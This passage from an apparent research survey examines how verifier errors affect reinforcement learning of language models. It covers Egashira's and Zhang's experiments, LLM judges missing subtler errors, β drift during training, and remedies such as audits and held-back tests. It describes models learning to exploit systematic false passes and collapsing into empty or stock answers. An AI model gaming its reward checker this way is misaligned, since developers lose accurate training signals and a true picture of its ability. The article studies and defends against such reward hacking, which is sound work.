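| Random: half of wrong answers pass | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Random: half of correct answers fail | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Systematic false fails (two rules) | 85.1–85.2% | 84.6–93.0% |
| Systematic false passes (three rules) | 64.3–69.2% | 50.8–54.3% |
| Systematic false passes (worst rule) | 0.6% | 2.0% |

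Systematic false fails did fairly little damage because the models learned to avoid whatever caused the rejections. Even a rule that at first rejected nearly every correct answer only delayed learning.

Systematic false passes were much worse. Under one kind of rule, β rose to nearly 100% by about step 50, so the checker passed almost every wrong answer. About a third of Qwen's answers and almost half of OLMo's were still wrong, but nearly all answers earned the same reward, so the advantages disappeared and learning stalled. Under the worst rule, the behaviour that earned false passes also interfered with correct working, so the models lost abilities they already had.

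The starting β predicted none of this. A random β of 50% lowered Qwen's accuracy by 3.4 percentage points, while a systematic error with a very low starting β could destroy a model's performance. Egashira and colleagues also narrowed one rule so that it passed only some of the wrong answers it had passed before. This lowered the starting β, but the models ended up less accurate, especially OLMo.

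The models learned the errors more easily when the errors were consistent. When the worst rule applied only half the time, the models did not exploit it and their accuracy was nearly normal. A repeatable false pass is more dangerous in training than an erratic one, even though repeatability is desirable in a factory tester.

The researchers invented these rules for a simple task, so the experiment shows what can happen but not how often. A 32-billion-parameter model showed the same pattern. Gupta and Joshi also describe failures with real LLM judges. In one study, 5 of 10 training runs on mathematics collapsed, mostly into empty answers. In another, 94% of a model's outputs became the same stock opening followed by no answer.

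### Weak unit tests as a reward

Ordinary test suites also make systematic errors, since a wrong program that passes a weak suite once will normally pass it every time. Rajan's audit of such suites left open whether training on them harms models. Zhang (2026) tested this in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, using MBPP, a set of short coding problems. Zhang preregistered the main comparisons and decided in advance to treat a loss of less than 1.5 percentage points as acceptable.

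Two groups of training runs used the same model, Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, with the same 250 problems and the same amount of computation. Each group had five runs of 400 steps. In one group, the model earned rewards by passing MBPP's original tests, about three per problem. In the other, an extended set of about 105 tests per problem replaced the originals. Zhang then scored all the models with extended tests on 292 problems they had not trained on.

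The original tests gave 8.4 percentage points more reward during training, but this inflation had almost no effect on ability. On the new problems, the models trained with the extended tests scored only 0.2 points higher, with a 95% upper limit of 0.75. Both groups improved on the starting model by about 2 to 3 points on MBPP, so the difference was not small merely because neither had learned anything.

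About 15% of the rewarded programs passed the original tests but failed the extended ones. Zhang classified all 2,821 of these apparent false passes under written rules, with a person ruling on disputed cases, and found that 47.6% of the programs were actually wrong (95% interval 36% to 61%). In most of the other cases, the extended tests were at fault because they rejected correct code, used invalid inputs or required a particular convention. The estimate started at 69% and fell as the review found more of these faults. Roughly 7% of all rewards therefore went to programs with real bugs.

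A cheap audit before training had predicted where the false passes would occur. For each problem, Zhang took 16 programs from the untrained model and calculated what share of those passing the original tests failed the extended ones. (Gupta and Joshi's 15.3% figure for MBPP comes from this audit. By Zhang's definition it is a share of passing programs, so it is closer to an escape rate than to a β.) On the 77 training problems that the audit flagged, 45.9% of rewarded programs were supposed false passes, compared with 2.1% on the rest. Two other small models gave similar results:

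| | Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B | DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation between audit and training | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.70 |
| Extra false passes on flagged problems (percentage points) | 43.8 | 45.6 | 34.4 |
| Supposed false passes that were truly wrong | 48% | 45% | 63% |

Zhang reviewed the Llama programs least thoroughly, so the 63% may be too high.

#### Why the false passes did not spread

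The models already wrote the same kinds of wrong programs before training, and training did not increase their share of the rewarded programs. When a group contains both correct programs and false passes, they earn equal rewards, so the reward favors neither. The whole reward goes to wrong code only when every pass in a group is false, which happened in 12% to 14% of the groups with at least one pass.

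Zhang's results probably differ from those of Egashira and colleagues because of how widely each error applied. Egashira's rules covered every problem, so a trick learned on one sum worked on all the others. A gap in one MBPP problem's test suite usually helps only on that problem, and Zhang's models had little time to learn it, since the published totals imply about 6,400 programs per run, or only about three encounters with each problem.

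Zhang limits the claims to models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, short problems and short training. A preregistered follow-up doubled the training to 800 steps for DeepSeek-Coder and Llama and found no growth in false passes. For Llama, however, the follow-up would have missed a rise of about four points 63% of the time. The main experiment also could not reliably detect a loss of ability between 0.2 and 1.5 points. There was a hint of harm on new problems whose original tests were weak. Qwen scored 1.6 points higher on these when trained with the extended tests, but DeepSeek-Coder scored 1.4 points lower.

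### Better models make subtler mistakes

A verifier can also become less reliable even when nobody is exploiting it. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) is the source of the survey's example of a verifier that missed most of the strong models' mistakes. The study had 15 models solve problems and then judge one another's solutions without seeing the correct answers. On mathematics, a judge with 72 billion parameters caught 68% of the wrong solutions by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those by the much stronger Qwen3-32B, so its β rose from 32% to 83%.

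Nearly every judge showed this pattern, on knowledge and language problems as well as mathematics. Zhou and colleagues found that weak models often make surface errors, such as contradicting themselves. A strong model's wrong solution is more likely to contain one early mistake followed by consistent reasoning, which makes it look much like a correct solution.

A stronger model can still have a lower escape rate, because it makes fewer mistakes. Suppose the judge passes 95% of correct solutions, and the model's success rate rises from 50% to 90% while β, the share of wrong solutions the judge passes, rises from 32% to 83%. The escape rate falls from 25% to 8.8%, but a developer who kept using the old β would expect 3.6%, less than half the true figure.

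Zhang found a similar pattern with two recent judges that read programs without running them. Each score is the chance that a judge rates a correct program above a false pass, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 0.89 on programs by small models but only 0.62 on programs it wrote itself. For MiMo-v2.5-Pro, the scores were 0.79 and 0.64. Each judge did about as poorly on the other's programs as on its own, which suggests that these two models' programs were harder to judge than the small models' programs.

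Both studies compare the outputs of different models, not one model as it trains. Gupta and Joshi note that nobody has directly measured how the β of an ordinary answer checker changes during training. They do report a case in which a weak judge scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training continued, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend.

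### What happens to a rate measured beforehand?

Training can raise β even if the verifier never changes and the model learns no new ways to fool it. Suppose 30% of a model's outputs are good and always pass. Of the bad outputs, 1% always pass and the rest always fail. Each round of training halves the ratio of failing to passing outputs.

| Rounds of training | Good outputs | β | Escape rate |
|---|---|---|---|
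| 0 | 30% | 1% | 2.3% |
| 5 | 91% | 24% | 2.3% |
| 10 | 97.5% | 91% | 2.3% |

Training removes the mistakes that the verifier catches and leaves the ones it misses, so β rises from 1% to 91%. The escape rate stays the same because good outputs and false passes earn equal rewards and so become more common at the same pace. This resembles Zhang's experiment, where the share of false passes among rewarded programs stayed roughly flat. If false passes are easier to produce than good outputs, as they were for Egashira and colleagues' models, the escape rate rises too.

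A β measured before training is therefore neither an estimate of the trained model's β nor an upper limit on it. Any calculation that uses the earlier value, such as the Rogan–Gladen correction, can give a wrong result even if the original measurement was perfect.

### Measuring again during training

Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own outputs at the start and end of training. A developer should probably check more often, especially early on. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, β could approach 100% within the first tenth of training, so a developer who waited until the end for the second check could waste most of the computation.

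A small audit can catch a failure this large. If a third of passes are wrong, a random sample of 20 passes will almost certainly include at least one false pass. But if only 5% are wrong, the same sample has a 36% chance of including no false passes, so detecting slow drift takes the larger samples that acceptance sampling requires. Auditing also gets harder as the model improves, because its remaining mistakes are subtler.

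A developer with an expensive but trustworthy verifier can also use it for some of the rewards. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect checker on one step in ten mostly fixed the cases where learning had stalled, but preventing a complete collapse required using it on half the steps. In most cases the models kept producing the feature that earned false passes, but learned to combine it with correct answers.

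### Holding some tests back

A held-back test's verdicts never affect training, so the model gets no reward for exploiting the test's gaps. It plays the same role as the road measurements that exposed Volkswagen. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (Ray, 2026) gives a small example with 16 wrong programs and 4 correct ones. A deliberately weak verifier that relied on visible tests passed all 20, while a stricter one with hidden tests passed only the 4 correct ones.

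Extra tests on the training problems can show that the reward is inflated, but the developer also needs new problems to find out whether the model's ability has suffered. Zhang's experiment used both, so it could separate 8.4 points of inflated reward from a 0.2-point difference in ability.

Held-back tests have errors too, as the faults in the extended MBPP tests showed. They may also share gaps with the reward tests, especially if the same person or model wrote both. They gradually stop being independent if the developer uses their results to choose between versions of the model, because this favors versions whose wrong answers pass those tests. A developer who does this needs another set of tests for the final measurement.

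### Searching for holes before training

Ray also tried to find verifier bugs before any training, by generating wrong outputs and checking them with both deliberately faulty verifiers and stricter versions. The faulty verifiers passed 83% of wrong mathematics answers, 87% of wrong software commands and 56% of wrong programs. The stricter versions passed none. For code, the biggest improvements came from checking the values a program returned and adding hidden tests.

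Ray then tried an existing open-source answer checker, which passed 10 of 60 answers that broke a stricter rule for stating the final answer. All 10 had the same problem. Another checker passed none of the 60, but it could read fewer answer formats, so a stricter verifier may reject more correct work in real use.

These searches take few resources, but a clean result covers only the outputs the search tried. Ray's tasks were very simple, and the strict verifiers' zero rates apply only to the generated cases. Zhang's audit had the same limitation on real tests. Programs written during training revealed weak tests on 74 problems that the audit had marked as clean, and the audit missed them mainly because 16 samples per problem were too few. The audit still helped in deciding what to repair, since the 18 worst test suites accounted for about half of the supposed false passes.

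Fixing a verifier's known flaws can also leave others in place. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers retrained an LLM judge on inputs that had fooled it. The average number of false passes in a training run fell from 655 to 42, and none of the eight earlier collapses happened again. But a new search found other inputs that the retrained judges wrongly accepted 9% to 31% of the time, so a developer would need to repeat the search after each repair.
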